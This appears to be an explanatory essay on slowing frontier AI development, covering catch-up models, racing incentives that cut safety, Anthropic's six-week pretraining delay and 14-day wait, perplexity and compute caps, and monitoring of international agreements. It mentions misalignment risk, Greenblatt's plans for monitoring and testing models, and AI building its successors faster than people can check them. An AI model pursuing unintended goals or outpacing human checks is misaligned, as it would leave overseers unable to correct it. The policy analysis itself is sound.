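
In the full model, research speeds up as developers get more computing power and better models. A follower that starts six months behind then takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but this doubling is an assumption. Li Gan took both numbers from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and worked backward to calculate that the follower would initially have to get 81% of its progress from diffusion.

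Nobody has measured that share, and the result depends heavily on it. All the followers in this table start six months behind.

| How the follower advances at first | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 81% diffusion | 12.0 months |
| 61% diffusion | 9.1 months |
| 41% diffusion | 7.6 months |
| Own research only | 6.0 months |
| Own research only, with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 months |

Chinese developers probably belong near the top of the table because they have much less compute than the American leaders and have allegedly relied on distillation. A big American rival belongs nearer the bottom and usually starts closer to the leader. For a rival three months behind with equal compute and no diffusion, the paper's formula gives a catch-up time of about 2.6 months.

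The paper also estimates that the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, but 29% if the leader pauses for 12 months and uses the freed compute for safety research.

That improvement depends on the danger ending as soon as one country builds AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, for example because that country can then protect everyone from the other's AI. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until it reaches that level too, the same pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. The starting risk is also an assumption, taken from an AI Futures Project scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The numbers are useful for comparing policies under these assumptions, but they aren't forecasts.

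### Why do close rivals cut safety?

A developer that could slow down and stay ahead may still choose not to. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a fixed level of ability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. If the team wins, s is the chance that its AI is safe. Safety work slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest value of ability minus s.

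The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. The model calls this enmity, e. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it is just as happy for the rival to win. If the teams know each other's abilities and the best team is ahead by Δ, it chooses

s = Δ / e (but never more than 1)

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the winner's AI has a 30% chance of being safe. With a lead of 0.05, the chance is 5%. If the leader took any more care, its rival would have a reason to cut safety and overtake it. The outcome can also get worse when there are more teams, or when teams know more about how close the others are.

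The results are this stark because the model assumes a single race with one winner, in which each team chooses its safety level only once. Real developers release many AI systems and can recover from losing first place, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done. That should make a close race less dangerous than the formula implies, at least until developers think one release will be decisive.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, three racing companies would take 18 months to make this progress, compared with 69 months if they followed a common rule on how much compute goes to capability research.

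Companies in this model hurry partly because the first to arrive gets a bigger commercial prize, and partly because each bears only some of the danger its speed creates for everyone. The prize matters more. Removing it before the other cause eliminates over 90% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 69% if that chance is 25%.

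The 18 months is another input, and Gan set the companies' desire to win so that they would put half their compute into capability research. Even so, the model illustrates how little time a modest cut in research gains. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% postpones the end of the period by only about four months, because total compute doubles every six months and makes up for much of the cut. Postponing the end to 69 months requires cutting the share to well under 1%.

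When only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly. But if every company immediately published its findings, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead. Teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model take the least care when they are closest to one another because, unlike companies that share everything, they can still win by cutting safety. Real open releases come with a delay and help foreign rivals, so they are much less likely to slow a race.

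### Can a leader pay for safety some other way?

A developer could do more safety research with compute that would otherwise serve customers, without cutting capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that every capability would still arrive at the same time. In the model, this shift lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the milder scenario. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

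That seems to improve safety without using up any of the lead, but the model takes the supply of compute as given. A real company pays for much of its compute with revenue from customers. If it serves them badly for long, it may lose them to rivals and have less compute later. Still, this is a good option for a company with a short lead, since lost revenue may be easier to recover than lost time.

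Some safety work needs time, whatever the budget. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted plans for addressing misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) by how much time is available.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments make a strong international agreement | Around 10 years |
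| B | The US government makes a longer American lead a top security priority | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company will spend much of its lead, without serious government help | A lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | Only a small group inside the company takes the problem seriously | Almost none, though the group gets about 3% of the compute |

These are Greenblatt's judgements about political will, not the output of a model. They are useful because the best safety work for three months differs from the best work for ten years. In three months, a company can improve its monitoring and security and test its models more thoroughly, but it probably can't develop a new way of training AI that is much easier to trust.

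The leading closed developers have recently matched each other in about three months, which is near the bottom of the range for Plan C. But Greenblatt measures the lead over companies that are less willing to spend time on safety. If the closest rival also slows down, the leader can wait longer and still stay ahead.

### What did Anthropic give up in November 2026?

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). On November 30, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

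Anthropic wanted the six-week delay mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The aim is to stop AI models from building their successors faster than people can check them.

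Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model.

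The estimate is so small mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run but not its research. Its staff could keep testing new methods and use the best ones when the run began in January. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, warns that delaying training creates an "algorithmic overhang", a stock of improvements available for the next model. The new model may come out six weeks late but be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November.

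Later models are then delayed much less. They are slowed mainly by the loss of any help the new model would have given researchers during those six weeks, when they still had the previous model. The delay therefore set back progress toward dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic continued it, because it would then apply to every new model. The table compares estimates for several measures. "Automated research" means AI that can do all of a company's AI research, and "automated office work" means AI that can do nearly all white-collar jobs.

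| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks to automated research, 4 weeks to automated office work |
| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months to automated research, 3.5 to 5 months to automated office work |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Even a wait at every step doesn't stop research, because researchers carry on with a model that is only slightly worse. The two estimates agree fairly well, but they don't confirm each other because they come from the same model.

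In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate and supposes that Claude might need only six more generations once AI starts improving itself. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks. The criticism is fair if the waits are meant to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) already forecasts automated research in 2027, partly because METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

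Waiting periods can also backfire when a rival is racing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a rule that makes the leader do its research with an older model raises the global risk from 80% to 87%. The rule slows the leader most near the end, when the models are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. It imposes a lag of months, so a 14-day wait would presumably have a much smaller effect.

The days of delay also don't fully measure what Anthropic gained. If better security prevents a theft, six weeks of work could protect months of lead. In the same model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months. Security work can therefore recover some of the time it takes, which most other safety work can't.

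### What limit could rivals agree on?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that all developers agree not to pass certain levels of perplexity and other measures until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next,

**Perplexity** = e^(average of −ln p)

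A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing at random among eight options. At a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the limit would set a minimum. Developers can measure perplexity during pretraining, before anyone has used the model for anything dangerous.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, it doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, it misses improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

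Larsen and colleagues add that a developer could cheat the limit by training an extremely capable model never to use the letter Z, which would make it worse at predicting ordinary text. They would still welcome the limit, but prefer other ways of slowing down.

Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Its co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

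That last objection is serious, because Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3 mainly with more reinforcement learning, and the new model caught up with Mythos 5 at attacking networks. A limit on pretraining would have done little to prevent that. Perplexity would work better as one of several measures, alongside private tests of dangerous skills.

Limiting compute avoids the need to measure capability. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, let outside auditors verify those disclosures, and devote no more than 15% of their compute to capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year. Auditors would still have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research,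 which is often difficult.

### Is it better to act alone or together?

A company that slows down alone can start immediately and can show others that a measure is practical. Amodei argues that competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices, partly because job candidates ask for them. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages other companies both to improve their safety and to race toward superintelligence.

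With a lead of about three months, a company can probably spend six weeks on a specific job, such as securing its model weights, and stay ahead. It can't do this repeatedly unless it rebuilds its lead in between or its rivals slow down too. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies described intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing all developers.

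Companies have made one joint commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six of them signed in September. It covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each company still gains just as much from going faster.

A binding American rule would solve the problem of competition between American companies, but not of competition with China. Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States can slow down and stay ahead because its real advantage over China is about nine times as much AI compute, not a few months of research. The AI Futures Project argues that slower American progress would also slow China, which would have less to distil or steal.

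Both arguments are reasonable, but they support a slowdown of months more strongly than one of years. If China depends heavily on diffusion, an American pause will slow it for a while, but it can still catch up through its own research. Parrack's argument also weakens if export controls fail or China pools its compute. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably need an international agreement.

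An agreement to stop would have a time limit even if both countries kept to it, because compute keeps growing during a pause and a country that cheats later can catch up sooner. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a secret effort by the follower would take 12 months to catch up with the leader if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after one year, and 5.7 months if it began after two.

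The paper works out how much monitoring would deter cheating. It gives each country an invented payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating successfully, and 1 for an open race, which follows if the other side discovers the cheating in time. With a 32% chance of discovery, the expected payoff from cheating is about 2.5 (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2), roughly the same as for keeping the agreement. But inspectors have less and less time to detect cheating, so monitoring has to become more intensive and expensive. After 18.9 months, it costs more than the countries gain from the agreement.

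The agreement can last until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but the countries never sign if it costs twice as much. Committing to the same safety research makes cooperation more valuable to both countries and can extend the agreement to 25.5 months. The exact dates depend on the invented payoffs, but cheaper ways to check compute use would help under almost any assumptions. Developers and governments can work on them before they agree to slow down.
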